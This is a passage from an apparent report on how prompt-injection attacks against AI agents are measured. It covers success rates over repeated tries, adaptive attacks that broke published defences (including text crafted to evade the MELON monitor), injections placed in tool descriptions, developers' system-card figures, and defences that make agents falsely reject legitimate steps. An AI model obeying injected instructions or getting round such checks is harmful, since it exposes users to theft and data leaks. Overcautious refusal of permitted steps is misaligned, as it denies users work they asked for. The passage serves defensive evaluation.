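More tries also give a judge more chances to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly counts 1% of failed attacks as successes, it will mark about 22% of completely safe scenarios as broken after 25 independent tries. Nguyen and colleagues asked Llama 2 the same 50 harmful requests 100 times each, without any jailbreak. With one try per request, none succeeded. After 100 tries, a judge that looked for refusal phrases counted all 50 as successes, while a language model judge counted 25. Some of the responses were incoherent or off topic, so the 100% figure is probably due more to the judge's mistakes than to Llama 2's behavior.

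An attacker who gets only one real chance may care more about reliability. *The Great Pretender* (2026) therefore counts a request as broken only if all *k* tries succeed. If the tries are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, this happens with probability *p*^*k*. When *k* is 2, the attack success rate is 1% for the agent with a 10% risk in every scenario. For the agent that always fails in a tenth of scenarios, the rate stays at 10% for any *k*.

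*DUMA-Bench* (2026), a security benchmark for agents, reports the ASR over all attempts along with a measure of reliability, the chance that *k* trials all succeed. If *c* of *n* trials succeeded, it estimates this chance as

$$\frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The estimated chance that *k* trials all succeed is the share of all possible groups of *k* observed trials that contain only successes. With three successes in four trials and *k* = 2, three of the six possible pairs qualify, so the estimate is 50%. Squaring the observed 75% would give 56%, but this method overestimates on average because the observed rate is uncertain.

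### Goals that differ in severity

The five goals in CAISI's experiment ranged from emailing a stranger a harmless message to holding the user's files for ransom. In the ransom attack, the agent had to email the user's five largest files to the attacker, delete the originals and the sent message, and then email the user a demand for money. The other three goals were running a malicious program, sending phishing emails, and giving a stranger a login code.

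An average treats these goals as equally important. CAISI argues for also reporting each one separately, because both the success rates and the consequences varied widely. The agent rarely stole files, but the damage could be severe enough to justify preparing for it. It often ran the malicious program, which is especially dangerous because doing so could enable further attacks.

Suppose attacks that try to make an assistant send a harmless email succeed 90% of the time, and attacks that try to make it leak the user's files succeed 10% of the time. A second assistant has the opposite rates, so both have an average success rate of 50%. If the email costs the user £10 and the leak costs £10,000, one attack of each kind would cost the first assistant's user about £1,000 on average and the second's about £9,000. The cost of a leak depends on which files the agent can reach, so a benchmark cannot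 provide that figure.

Averages also depend on which goals the testers include. Adding a sixth goal that always succeeds would raise CAISI's 57% average to 64% with no change in the agent. Chouldechova and colleagues warn that testers rarely make different categories of harm equally difficult. The ransom attack's many steps may partly explain why the agent rarely completed it.

Reporting results separately for each goal leaves fewer runs per result. A hundred runs split evenly across five goals give only 20 for each, and an attack that never achieves a goal in 20 runs could still have a true success rate of almost 14% for that goal.

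### How much a result can vary by chance

That limit comes from asking how high the true rate could be before the observed result would become surprising. If a tester sees no successes in *n* independent trials, the usual 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which this would happen only 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05$$

For *n* = 100, the upper limit *p* is 2.95%. A common shortcut, 3/*n*, gives 3%. An agent that resists all 100 attacks could still fail about once in 34 tries. If it failed at that rate in every scenario, an attacker with 25 tries would succeed about 53% of the time. To bring the upper limit down to 0.1%, the tester would need about 3,000 trials without a successful attack.

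This calculation assumes that the trials are independent, but agent benchmarks usually reuse the same tasks and attack goals across trials. AgentDojo's original 629 scenarios combine 97 user tasks with 27 attack goals. InjecAgent builds all of its 1,054 cases from 17 user tasks and 62 attack goals, so a weakness in how an agent handles one user task can affect 62 cases.

Zhan and colleagues found that attack success was more strongly associated with the user task than with the attack goal. On a scale from 0 to 1, the associations were 0.28 and 0.18 for attacks that harm the user directly, and 0.31 and 0.20 for data theft. Attacks worked better in fields that could plausibly contain any text, such as a tweet, than in fields where readers expect something specific, such as the name of a calendar event. The overall success rate therefore depends on which 17 user tasks the researchers wrote.

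A standard correction estimates how many independent cases a set of related ones is worth. If *n* cases fall into equal groups of *m*, and ρ measures how similar the results within a group are, then

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

The paper does not report ρ, but even a value of 0.1 would make the 1,054 cases equivalent to about 148 independent ones. GPT-4's 23.3% would then have a margin of error of about 6.8 percentage points instead of 2.6. This margin accounts only for shared user tasks, and shared attack goals would widen it further.

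Repeating the same scenarios measures an agent's behaviour on them more precisely but does not show how it handles other tasks. Hofer and colleagues tested four versions of each attack six times on 80 pairs, for a total of 1,920 runs, but the pairs contain only 20 user tasks and 16 attack goals. To estimate the full uncertainty, a tester can repeatedly draw random samples of whole user tasks and attack goals, recalculate the success rate each time, and see how much it varies.

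The arena's published confidence intervals are probably too narrow for similar reasons. Dziemian and colleagues report a 4.82% success rate for agents with ordinary tools, with a 95% interval from 4.68% to 4.96%. The standard formula gives an interval that narrow for about 90,000 independent chats. But the chats came from at most 464 people, who worked on no more than 18 scenarios of this kind and often reused ideas that had already worked. A second contest with different people and scenarios could easily produce a rate outside the interval.

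### When an attacker can try again

CAISI recommends testing several attempts when an attacker can easily repeat an attack. This is usually the case in direct misuse. The employee who wants the assistant to pay his own company can keep rephrasing the request unless the provider suspends his account or his employer reads the logs.

An outsider who relies on planted text has less control. They can send 25 invoices, but each one may alert the user or a spam filter. Suppose that on each try the attack succeeds with probability *p*, someone notices and blocks the attacker with probability *c*, and otherwise the attacker can try again. The chance of success within *K* tries is then

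$$\frac{p}{p+c}\Big(1-(1-p-c)^K\Big)$$

If *p* and *c* are both 10%, an attacker with 25 tries succeeds about 50% of the time, compared with 93% if nobody notices the attempts. Further tries would barely help, because by then the attacker has almost certainly either succeeded or been blocked. A test that allows 25 tries with no risk of detection therefore overstates the danger to a user who would notice strange invoices.

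An attacker who doesn't care which user they hit can get many tries from a single piece of text. If 1,000 agents read the same poisoned web page and each has an independent 0.1% chance of obeying it, the attacker has about a 63% chance of at least one victim. Dziemian and colleagues consider low success rates a meaningful risk when agents process thousands of outside documents a day. Most of those documents contain no attack, however, so attackers get fewer tries than the number of documents read.

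An outside attacker with access to the same assistant can also practise. They can test invoices on their own account, where the victim sees none of the failures, and send only the one that worked. However, when Dziemian and colleagues reran successful arena attacks on the same Claude and GPT models, the success rates were 50% or higher, well short of certainty. A careful attacker would therefore test the winning invoice several more times before sending it.

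## Whether a low success rate shows that an agent is robust

Suppose a company tests its assistant with 1,000 hostile invoices and the assistant pays two of them. The assistant is robust if someone trying to rob the company through an invoice would rarely succeed. The low count supports that conclusion only if the test attacks were about as strong as a real attacker's, they aimed at outcomes a real attacker would want, and the result holds for other tasks and other places where hostile text can enter.

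Without those premises, the test gives only a lower limit. If *T* is the set of attacks the testers tried and *F* is the larger set that a real attacker could try, then

$$\max_{a\in T}\mathrm{ASR}(a)\;\le\;\max_{a\in F}\mathrm{ASR}(a)$$

Apart from random variation, the best attack in a test cannot succeed more often than the best attack available. A high success rate is therefore enough to show that an agent is vulnerable, but a low rate shows little unless there is reason to think the best tested attack is nearly as effective as the best available one.

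### Attacks made for the system under test

In January 2025, CAISI tested an agent running on the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the most resistant models on AgentDojo. The model withstood known attacks much better than the version it replaced. CAISI's staff and red-teamers from the UK AI Security Institute then wrote new attacks for this model. They developed the attacks on a random subset of the user tasks in the office workspace environment and tested them on tasks they had set aside. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 11% for the strongest existing one.

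The testers set some tasks aside while developing the attacks, so the 81% cannot come from attacks that merely exploit the wording of the development tasks. The new attacks also worked in the Slack, travel and banking environments, so an attacker might not need to know much about the victim's set-up. The model is now old, so the 81% does not indicate how often attacks on current agents would succeed. But it does show that the 11% was low in good part because the attacks were old.

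In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences. Most of the papers introducing these defences had reported attack success rates near zero, but their tests used either fixed attacks or general-purpose search programs not adapted to the defence. Nasr and colleagues attacked each defence with the method they thought most likely to break it, choosing from gradient search, reinforcement learning, an evolutionary search and a contest with over 500 human participants. Their attack success rate exceeded 90% against most of the defences.

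Several of the defences protect agents, and two of these change only the prompt. Spotlighting marks off trusted text from untrusted text, and prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the outside material. AgentDojo's static attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against these two defences, but the evolutionary search succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. The attack success rate against Meta-SecAlign rose from 2% to 96%. Three of the four separate classifiers that screen text for injections let the attack through more than 90% of the time, and the fourth let it through 71% of the time.

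MELON, another of the 12 defences, runs the agent twice. In the second run, it replaces the user's request with a request to summarise the tool results. If the agent makes the same tool call in both runs, the call probably came from the outside text, so MELON flags it. The search got past MELON 76% of the time when the attacker didn't know the defence existed. When the attacker knew how MELON worked, the search soon produced text that gave different instructions depending on whether the agent was summarising, and its success rate rose to 95%.

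Nasr and colleagues showed that the defences can be broken but did not try to measure how hard that is. They assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power, and when the defence was a classifier, their search received its confidence score after every try. The outsider with the invoice would normally see neither that score nor the assistant's reply. The original papers also used different benchmarks, several of them for chatbots, so the 12 rates can't be used to rank the defences. But Zhan, Fang and colleagues had already bypassed eight defences for agents, with success rates consistently above 50%, in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (2025).

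An adaptive test is not necessarily a strong one. AutoInject's success rate against Meta-SecAlign-70B was 22%, compared with 96% in the other test. The two tests used different tasks, so the rates are only roughly comparable, but a team that used only AutoInject would have judged the model to be much more robust.

The best available attacker also changes over time. In 2025, Nasr and colleagues found that people collectively broke every scenario in a subset, while the evolutionary search broke 69% of them. Anthropic likewise writes that human researchers consistently outperform automated systems at finding creative attacks. OpenAI's GPT-Red has since outperformed a human crowd, though it had more access to its target. Evidence that an agent withstood the best attackers may therefore be out of date a year later.

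### Goals close to the user's task

A test can use strongly worded attacks and still cover too few attack goals. One of AgentDojo's goals is to change the password on the user's bank account, which is unrelated to a task such as paying a bill. An agent might reject any text that plainly abandons the user's task but still accept small changes to the task itself. Searching harder for ways to get the password changed would not reveal that weakness.

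Gong, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested that possibility in October in *On Task, Off Track*. They took the correct next step from a benchmark's own solution and had a language model propose altered versions of it, each with an instruction asking the agent for that version. One set of versions is merely incorrect, and the other is harmful by criteria based on the usage policies of OpenAI and Anthropic. For example, in one banking task the user wants a recurring payment of 50 to begin on 1 April. The incorrect version begins it on 2 April, and the harmful version pays 51. In samples of the versions written for agents, human reviewers agreed that 98% of the first set were incorrect and 92% of the second were harmful.

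The attacks were simple. At each point where an agent read outside text, it faced three plain instructions of each kind, with no template to make them persuasive. The researchers fixed the instructions in advance and used the same ones for every model. The table gives the AgentDojo results for five of the seven models, after one try and after three.

| Agent's model | Fixed goals | Near-target, incorrect | Near-target, harmful |
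|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.8% / 2.3% | 13.7% / 32.4% | 2.1% / 5.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 2.2% / 5.9% | 16.4% / 32.2% | 4.2% / 8.3% |
| Meta-SecAlign-70B | 1.6% / 1.6% | 9.6% / 21.5% | 2.2% / 5.2% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.0% / 1.5% | 5.4% / 10.9% | 2.1% / 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.7% / 1.5% | 3.4% / 7.5% | 1.4% / 2.8% |

When the attacker gets three tries, GPT-5.6 Sol looks 14 times as vulnerable to the incorrect goals as to the fixed ones. Part of that gap comes from how success is checked. A fixed goal counts as achieved only if the environment ends up in the state the attacker wanted, which can take several calls. A near-target goal that involves a tool counts as soon as the agent makes one call with the right tool and key arguments. Gong and colleagues acknowledge this difference. It makes the multiple of 14 unreliable, but it seems unlikely to explain the whole gap.

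It is debatable whether the incorrect outcomes should count as successful attacks. One reason to count them is that the outsider, not the user, chose the new date. The check also excludes any deviation the agent made on the same task without an attack, so ordinary mistakes do not explain the rate. And the invoice thief needs to make the same kind of change, to one argument of a legitimate call. However, hardly anyone profits from a payment that starts a day late, and a note in a payment record about when to pay can look like information the agent is supposed to use. AgentDyn, the study's second agent benchmark, deliberately includes outside instructions that help the user.

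The incorrect goals are best read as a measure of how easily an outsider can steer the agent. The harmful goals are more relevant for estimating damage, and they produce a much smaller increase. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate rises from 2.3% with fixed goals to 5.7% with harmful ones. These percentages are consistent with roughly 130 to 145 tested positions, or about three successes against eight, a difference that chance could produce. The rate rises for all seven models, but they all faced the same instructions, so their results are not independent. Sol's gap is wider on AgentDyn, at 2.1% for fixed goals and 14.7% for harmful ones. Even the harmful goals vary widely in severity, from overpaying by one unit to deleting a user's code repository.

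Gong and colleagues do not claim that staying close to the user's task helps an attacker who already has a specific goal. An attacker who wants to steal money, for example, gains nothing from a changed date. The attacker would have to make the theft resemble the user's task, such as by changing the account number on a payment to the real supplier. The study did not test whether attackers can generally do this.

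### The same text in a different place

AgentDojo normally puts its attacks in a tool's output, but agents also read tool descriptions, which outside suppliers write for the tools they provide. Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026) compared the two entry points in May in *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*. They ran 13 models through AgentDojo's four environments, with identical attack text either in a tool's output or in that tool's description. The user tasks, attack goals, harness and success checks stayed the same.

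When the attack moved from tool outputs to tool descriptions, 35 of the 78 possible pairs of models (44.9%) changed order in the ranking. Two unrelated rankings would disagree on about half of all pairs, so knowing which of two models was safer against poisoned outputs was little help in predicting which was safer against poisoned descriptions. The attack success rate rose from 8.8% on outputs to 74.6% on descriptions for Gemini 3 Flash, and fell from 54.9% to 6.8% for GPT-4.1.

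GPT-5.4 is the clearest example of how a low success rate can mislead. It resisted all 403 attacks in tool outputs, but when the same text appeared in tool descriptions, the attacks succeeded in 18% to 41% of runs, depending on the environment.

For most models, testing outputs alone only slightly understated the attack success rate at the weaker entry point. The median gap was 1.4 percentage points. The average was 9.1 points, but it drops to 2.1 without Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4. Some of the 35 reversals probably involve models with similar rates, and a few models had only 25 runs in one environment. Sakib and colleagues also used one main style of attack text. Only 15 pairs of models changed order when they compared a ranking based on outputs with one based on each model's weaker entry point.

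The new entry point also matters only if an attacker can reach it. The outsider who emails an invoice cannot edit the payment tool's description. A company that installs tools only from its bank faces less risk from tool descriptions than one that connects its assistant to whatever tools it finds online.

A defence can likewise work against attacks in tool outputs but fail against attacks in tool descriptions. On the banking tasks, with three models, repeating the user's request cut the success rate of attacks in outputs from 18.1% to 10.4%, but the rate for attacks in descriptions rose from 51.1% to 54.6%. Removing unneeded tools, after taking their descriptions into account, cut both rates to zero, but the agents completed far fewer user tasks.

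Results carried over better between tasks than between entry points. When Sakib and colleagues used three environments to predict which entry point would be weaker in the fourth, they were right 76.9% of the time (95% interval: 59.6% to 92.3%). CAISI also found that new attacks carried over from one environment to three others. These findings suggest that a weakness found on one kind of task will often reappear on another, but not always. Hofer and colleagues' general attack on GPT-5 never worked in the travel environment.

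### What developers publish about their own models

Developers now report prompt injection success rates in system cards, the safety documents they release with new models. The main figures for recent models come from different tests.

| Model | Source of the attacks | Attempts | Safeguards outside the model | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | GPT-Red | Average per query | Not specified with the figure | 0.21% |
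| GPT-5.6 Sol (August 2026 update) | GPT-Red | Average per query | Not specified with the figure | 3.77% |
| Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) | Gray Swan benchmark | 1 / 15 | Not specified with the figure | 0.2% / 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, coding | Gray Swan's adaptive Shade tool | 1 | Off / on | 7.03% / 2.09% |

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra resisted 99.79% of attacks and the earlier model resisted 96.23%. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives the earlier model's result as a 3.77% attack success rate, and notes that it measures attempts in OpenAI's test environments rather than the chance of a breach in real use. OpenAI has also retired two older injection tests because recent models score close to the maximum on them.

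The Opus 5 figures come from Anthropic's card, quoted in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026). The card also gives results for other developers' models on Gray Swan's test. With 15 attempts, attacks succeeded 16.5% of the time against Meta's Muse Spark, the most resistant of these models, and 20.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol.

A developer can make the same model look safe or unsafe by choosing which figure to quote. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reported no successful attacks in 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, even without safeguards. The card also reported that when the agent operated a computer through its graphical interface with extended reasoning on, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1%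 with them.

VentureBeat reports that professional red-teamers had a success rate of about 31% against Opus 4.8, before safeguards, in browser tests on 129 web environments that Anthropic had kept out of training. For Opus 5, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives a rate of zero across 129 scenarios and describes this as a result for Anthropic's own software. If the newer figure includes safeguards, the drop from 31% to zero combines the improvement in the model with the effect of the safeguards and software around it. Zero successes in 129 independent scenarios would also be compatible with a true rate of up to 2.3%. That limit allows only for chance, and attacks that nobody tried could push the rate higher.

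### Progress against the attacks people have tried

These figures are the strongest evidence of real progress where the test and the number of attempts allowed stayed the same. On Gray Swan's benchmark, the attack success rate within 15 attempts fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5, and the single-attempt rate fell from 0.5% to 0.2%. Anthropic also reports that injection resistance improved more than anything else in its agent safety tests, across coding, computer use and browsing. Many real attackers reuse text they found somewhere, and an agent that ignores such text is safer for its user even if a specialist could still break it. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* likewise describes current models as increasingly robust to known static attacks.

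It is harder to say how far progress against one attacker extends to others. After OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks, GPT-Red rarely succeeded against it. Yet on Gray Swan's benchmark, GPT-5.6 Sol was barely better than GPT-5.5, with attack success rates of 20.0% and 20.8% within 15 attempts. The two tests may differ in ways that affect the results, and a competitor published the Gray Swan figures. Still, we would expect these results if the training had mostly taught the model to resist GPT-Red specifically.

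The same doubt applies to Astra's 0.21%. OpenAI trained Astra with an extended version of the GPT-Red method and then tested it with GPT-Red. For its static jailbreak tests, OpenAI took half of the prompts from an attacker that had supplied no training data. It doesn't say it did the same for the injection tests, although it also had Gray Swan test the model.

A comparison across years would be even weaker. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that "very strong" attacks in an earlier Gray Swan test succeeded 4.7% of the time on one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within a hundred. That test and the one in which Opus 5 scored 0.2% may have used attacks of quite different strength, so the drop from 4.7% to 0.2% does not necessarily mean a 20-fold improvement.

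### Whether only adaptive tests count

Nasr and colleagues would give results from static attack sets almost no weight as evidence of robustness. They observe that defences with near-zero reported attack success rates on public benchmarks are often among the easiest to break with new attacks. A developer can train on a fixed set of attacks, deliberately or not, and a real attacker can use different ones. By Nasr and colleagues' standard, evaluators should try as hard as possible to break the system, and even if they fail, they have not shown that it is robust.

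This seems right for a claim that an agent will resist a determined attacker. Static tests are still useful for other purposes. They show with little effort whether an update has reopened an old weakness, and a high static rate is a bad sign under any interpretation. Everyone can run the same static attacks on every model, whereas an adaptive rate depends on the attackers' skill, access and budget. If one team reports 5% and another 50%, the second team may have had better attackers rather than a weaker agent.

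An adaptive test can also assume more access than the attacker has. The outsider who sends a single invoice and never sees a reply is closer to a static attacker than to a search program that receives scores after thousands of tries. But the outsider may be able to practise on their own copy of the assistant, or borrow text that someone else developed with such a program. CAISI's attacks worked on tasks and in environments that were not used to develop them. A developer who relies on the attacker's lack of feedback therefore needs a reason to think that practice elsewhere would not help.

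### Guarantees that do not depend on the attacks tested

Some designers limit what the agent can do even after an attack has fooled the model, so that they don't have to infer robustness from a low success rate. Gong and colleagues summarise two such systems. CaMeL separates the agent's trusted sequence of steps from outside data and restricts where that data can flow. Progent checks each tool call against written rules about what the agent may do. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* mentions a third, Microsoft's FIDES, which also controls the flow of information.

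For the assistant that pays invoices, the harness could allow payments only to accounts that the user has saved. Ordinary code would enforce this rule, so the harness would refuse to pay any other account even if the outsider's invoice completely convinced the model. The company would not need to estimate how persuasive future attacks might be or worry that its red team had missed an effective phrase.

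But the guarantee covers only what the rule forbids. The rule about saved accounts would stop the copied invoice with a changed account number, but not an instruction to pay a genuine supplier 51 instead of 50. If the rule allowed payment to any account listed on an invoice, the copied invoice would get through too, even in a system that kept planted instructions from changing the agent's plan. Near-target attacks are hard for these designs to stop because the harmful call may differ from the legitimate one in a single argument. A stricter rule stops more of them but also blocks the first payment to an honest new supplier.

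The software must also enforce the rule correctly. The outsider must have no way to add an account to the saved list, and every tool that can move money must go through the check. Red teams can look for gaps in this enforcement, and programmers can usually close the gaps they find permanently. By contrast, Nasr and colleagues found that combining several classifiers did not stop their attacks, although they still recommend classifiers as a defense that takes few resources and blocks unsophisticated attacks.

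## Measuring ordinary task performance alongside attacks

Testers measure how well an agent does its ordinary work as well as how often attacks succeed, because an agent can avoid some attacks by not doing its work. An assistant that never opens invoices will never pay one planted by an attacker, but it also won't pay its user's bills. Suppose testers give an assistant 100 bills to pay in each of four conditions.

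| | No defence | Defence on |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 90 paid | 85 paid |
| Attack present | 50 paid | 60 paid |

With no attack and no defence, the assistant does its job well, paying 90 of the 100 bills. Turning on the defence lowers that to 85, even when nobody attacks. With the defence still on, an attack lowers it further, to 60. If a tester published only the 60, readers could not tell how many of the 40 failures were due to the assistant, the attack or the defence.

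### Definitions of utility

An agent's benign utility is the share of user tasks it completes with no attack present. Testers can measure how much a defence reduces benign utility by comparing runs with the defence on and off. Utility under attack is the share of attacked runs in which the agent still completes the user task. Researchers disagree about whether a run should count towards this share if the agent pays the user's bills as asked but also pays the attacker.

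In AgentDojo, Debenedetti and colleagues do not count it, because they require the agent to complete the user task "without any adversarial side effects". By contrast, Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues (2026), in *RAISED*, count every attacked run in which the agent fulfils the user's request, whatever else it does. Let *T* be 1 if the agent completes the user task and *A* be 1 if it achieves the attack goal. The two measures are then roughly

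$$U_{\text{safe}}=P(T=1,\,A=0),\qquad U_{\text{any}}=P(T=1)=U_{\text{safe}}+P(T=1,\,A=1)$$

AgentDojo's definition is slightly stricter than *U*_safe because it also rules out side effects from attacks that only partly succeed. For example, an agent that books the attacker's expensive hotel but never emails the user's data has caused a side effect without achieving the whole attack goal.

The choice affects published results. Dhouib and colleagues ran AgentDojo on an undefended agent using Gemma-4-12B, a small open model, and reported a utility under attack of 64.0% and an attack success rate of 39.5%. These add up to 103.5%, so the agent must have completed both the user's task and the attacker's in at least 3.5% of runs.

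Chen and colleagues use another definition for AutoInject, their trained attacker, which gets up to 260 tries at each scenario. A scenario scores 1 if the attack succeeds and the agent completes the user task in the same try. It scores 0 if attacks succeed only in tries where the user task fails. If no attack succeeds, it scores 1 if the agent completes the user task in any try.

Under this rule, utility under attack can exceed benign utility. GPT-5-nano completed 80.4% of tasks without an attack and scored 90.2% with one. On the banking tasks, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 75.0% to 98.5%. Chen and colleagues attribute the rise to how they trained their attacker, which earns part of its reward when the agent completes the user task.

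Repeated tries probably also explain much of the rise. An agent that completes a task half the time will complete it at least once in ten independent tries about 99.9% of the time. When Chen and colleagues removed both the training and the comparison score, GPT-5-nano's utility under attack on the banking tasks stayed at 87.5%, the same as with the full method. These scores overstate how well the assistant would serve a user who asks it to pay a bill, because that user gives it only one try.

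### Why an attacker may want the user's task to succeed

Chen and colleagues consider an attack more dangerous if the assistant still completes the user's task, because the user may never notice the attack. If the assistant pays the outsider but doesn't pay the genuine bills, the suppliers will complain and the user will look at the account. If it pays those bills too, the theft may stay hidden until someone checks the accounts, and the outsider can send another invoice next month.

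*The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić et al., 2026) classifies prompt injections along nine dimensions, one of which is whether the attacker intends the user's task to succeed. It labels three of six publicly documented attacks on real systems as task-preserving. In one, a user asked a coding agent to resolve an issue in a public GitHub repository. The agent worked on the issue, but text planted in it also led the agent to copy information from private repositories into a public pull request.

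Another of these attacks, on Microsoft 365 Copilot, needed a reply from the user after the task was done. The assistant wrote the summary the user had asked for and then asked whether it had helped. Once the user answered yes or no, the assistant saved a malicious instruction to its memory. A test that checked only the quality of the summary would have missed the attack.

Some attacks can succeed only if the user's task fails. For example, an outsider who changes the account number on a real supplier's invoice gets the money only if the payment doesn't reach the supplier. Other attackers may want the agent to stop working. Debenedetti and colleagues tested texts meant to cause this, such as a plain request to stop and a demand to solve a CAPTCHA. None disrupted the user's task more than their ordinary attack, which had a different goal.

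Attackers can also find it difficult to leave the user's task intact. Chen and colleagues tested whether attack text developed on a few banking tasks would work on eight other pairs of user task and attack goal. Against Gemini 2.5 Flash, the text achieved the attack goal 55.8% of the time, but the agent completed the user's task only 6.7% of the time, compared with 50% without an attack. Therefore, at most about one in eight successful attacks could have gone unnoticed because the agent also completed the user's task.

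### Two agents with the same success rate

Suppose testers run 100 attacks against each of two agents and record both outcomes of every run.

| Outcome | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Only the user task done | 40 | 70 |
| Both the user task and the attack goal done | 30 | 0 |
| Only the attack goal done | 0 | 30 |
| Neither done | 30 | 0 |
| **Attack success rate** | 30% | 30% |
| **User task completed, in any run** | 70% | 70% |
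| **AgentDojo's utility under attack** | 40% | 70% |

The agents score the same under Dhouib and colleagues' definition, but B does its job safely in 70 runs and A in only 40. Successful attacks on A are also harder to notice, because A still finishes the user's task in all 30. When an attack on B succeeds, the user's bills go unpaid, so the user has a reason to investigate.

AgentDojo's definition distinguishes A from B, but not from an agent that completes only the user task in 40 runs, only the attack goal in 30 and neither in 30. That agent would also have a 30% attack success rate and 40% utility under attack, although it would never complete the user task when an attack succeeded. Testers should therefore report how many runs complete only the user task, only the attack goal, both and neither. A tester who checks both outcomes of each run already has these counts.

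If a paper gives only the attack success rate and *U*_any, readers can still work out limits on how often both happened:

$$\max(0,\ \mathrm{ASR}+U_{\text{any}}-1)\ \le\ P(T=1,A=1)\ \le\ \min(\mathrm{ASR},\ U_{\text{any}})$$

For agents A and B, the limits are 0 and 30 runs, and the two agents sit at opposite ends.

He et al. used an evolutionary search to attack two trained versions of Qwen3.6-27B in 40 scenarios. One was trained with SecOPD, an earlier defence, and the other with PIPETTE, their own system, which trains agents on a more varied collection of attacks. The SecOPD agent completed 37 user tasks (92.5%) and 12 attack goals (30%), while the PIPETTE agent completed 36 user tasks (90%) and 2 attack goals (5%).

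SecOPD completed slightly more user tasks than PIPETTE, but fewer of them safely, meaning without also carrying out the attacker's goal. SecOPD did both in at least 9 scenarios, so at most 28 of its 37 completions were safe, compared with at least 34 for PIPETTE. The undefended model completed 39 user tasks but carried out the attacker's goal in 28 of the 40 scenarios, so at most 12 of its completions were safe. He et al. warn that higher utility under attack does not necessarily mean safer work.

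### False rejection

A false rejection is a legitimate action or task that a defence blocks, such as the first payment to an honest new supplier. Testers can count false rejections per document, per action or per task, and the rates will differ. If a detector wrongly flags 2% of harmless documents and its errors are independent, it will interfere with about 18% of tasks that require the agent to read ten such documents.

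Training can also cause an agent to reject legitimate steps, even when there is no separate detector. In one of Dhouib and colleagues' examples, a user wanted to change a password, and the agent could use its tools to fetch the required verification code. The undefended agent fetched the code and finished the task, but the defended agent stopped to ask the user for the code, even though the user had told it to complete the whole task alone.

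Dhouib and colleagues saw this kind of failure with both earlier training-based defences they studied. They suggest that the training strongly discourages a model from following directions in tool outputs but gives it little practice at following legitimate ones. The examples do not establish how common the failure is.

Defences may greatly reduce benign utility where tasks depend on outside instructions. SecAlign++, the training method behind Meta-SecAlign, lowered the Gemma agent's benign utility from 84.5% to 77.3% on AgentDojo. On AgentDyn, where the agent must often follow directions from third parties, benign utility fell from 61.7% to 45.6%. Dhouib and colleagues' own method, RAISED, trains the model to act on poisoned material as it would if the attack were absent. Its training includes many tasks with legitimate outside instructions, and the agent's benign utility on AgentDyn was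 60.0%.

A fall in benign utility measures false rejections only indirectly, because the tasks a defence helps the agent complete offset the tasks it blocks. If a defence blocks ten tasks and helps the agent complete ten others it would have failed, benign utility does not change. Debenedetti and colleagues found that several defences raised GPT-4o's benign utility. Repeating the user's request after each tool call raised it from 69% to 86%, presumably by keeping the model focused on the request.

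To find false rejections directly, a tester has to compare results on the same tasks with and without the defence. Each task needs several runs, since agents sometimes fail by chance. The tester also has to read the logs of failed runs, because an error in the test environment can look like a false rejection.

### What defences cost in practice

He and colleagues tested several defences on the small model Qwen3-4B. The table gives benign utility on AgentDojo's 97 user tasks and average results for five static attacks, each run on 420 pairs of user task and attack goal. PromptGuard and PIGuard are classifiers that screen outside text for injections. Utility under attack here includes runs in which the attack also succeeded.

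| Defence | Benign utility | Utility under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% | 44.5% | 33.3% |
| Repeating the user's request | 60.8% | 49.1% | 17.1% |
| PromptGuard | 63.9% | 25.5% | 10.3% |
| PIGuard | 63.9% | 33.8% | 3.3% |
| MELON | 54.6% | 37.7% | 3.9% |
| CaMeL | 57.7% | 37.0% | 1.7% |
| PIPETTE | 64.9% | 57.9% | 0.5% |

PromptGuard does not appear to reduce task completion when there is no attack. But under ChatInject, an attack that imitates the markers between messages in the model's input, the agent with PromptGuard completed only 16.19% of user tasks, compared with 31.90% for the undefended agent and 58.10% for the agent trained with PIPETTE. The attack itself succeeded in only one of 420 runs (0.24%) with PromptGuard, compared with 1.43% of runs with PIPETTE.

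When PromptGuard flags an email or document, the harness discards all of it, including the information the agent needs. Anyone who can add suspicious text to a genuine invoice could therefore stop the assistant from paying it. Neither testing only without attacks nor measuring only the attack success rate would reveal this weakness.

Without attacks, the model trained with PIPETTE completed 63 of 97 tasks, compared with 60 for the undefended model. This difference is too small to show that the training improved the agent, but it suggests that the training did no great harm. On Llama-3.1-8B, the trained model completed 40 tasks and the undefended model completed 39.

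Simpler training reduced the Llama agent's ordinary task performance much more. He and colleagues trained two versions of the agent on RL-Hammer's attacks, one by copying and one with rewards. The version trained by copying had looked safer, with an attack success rate of 15% against 25%. However, it completed only 15 of the 97 clean tasks, while the version trained with rewards completed 29 and the original model 39. Some of its apparent robustness may come from failing to finish tasks in general, including the attacker's.

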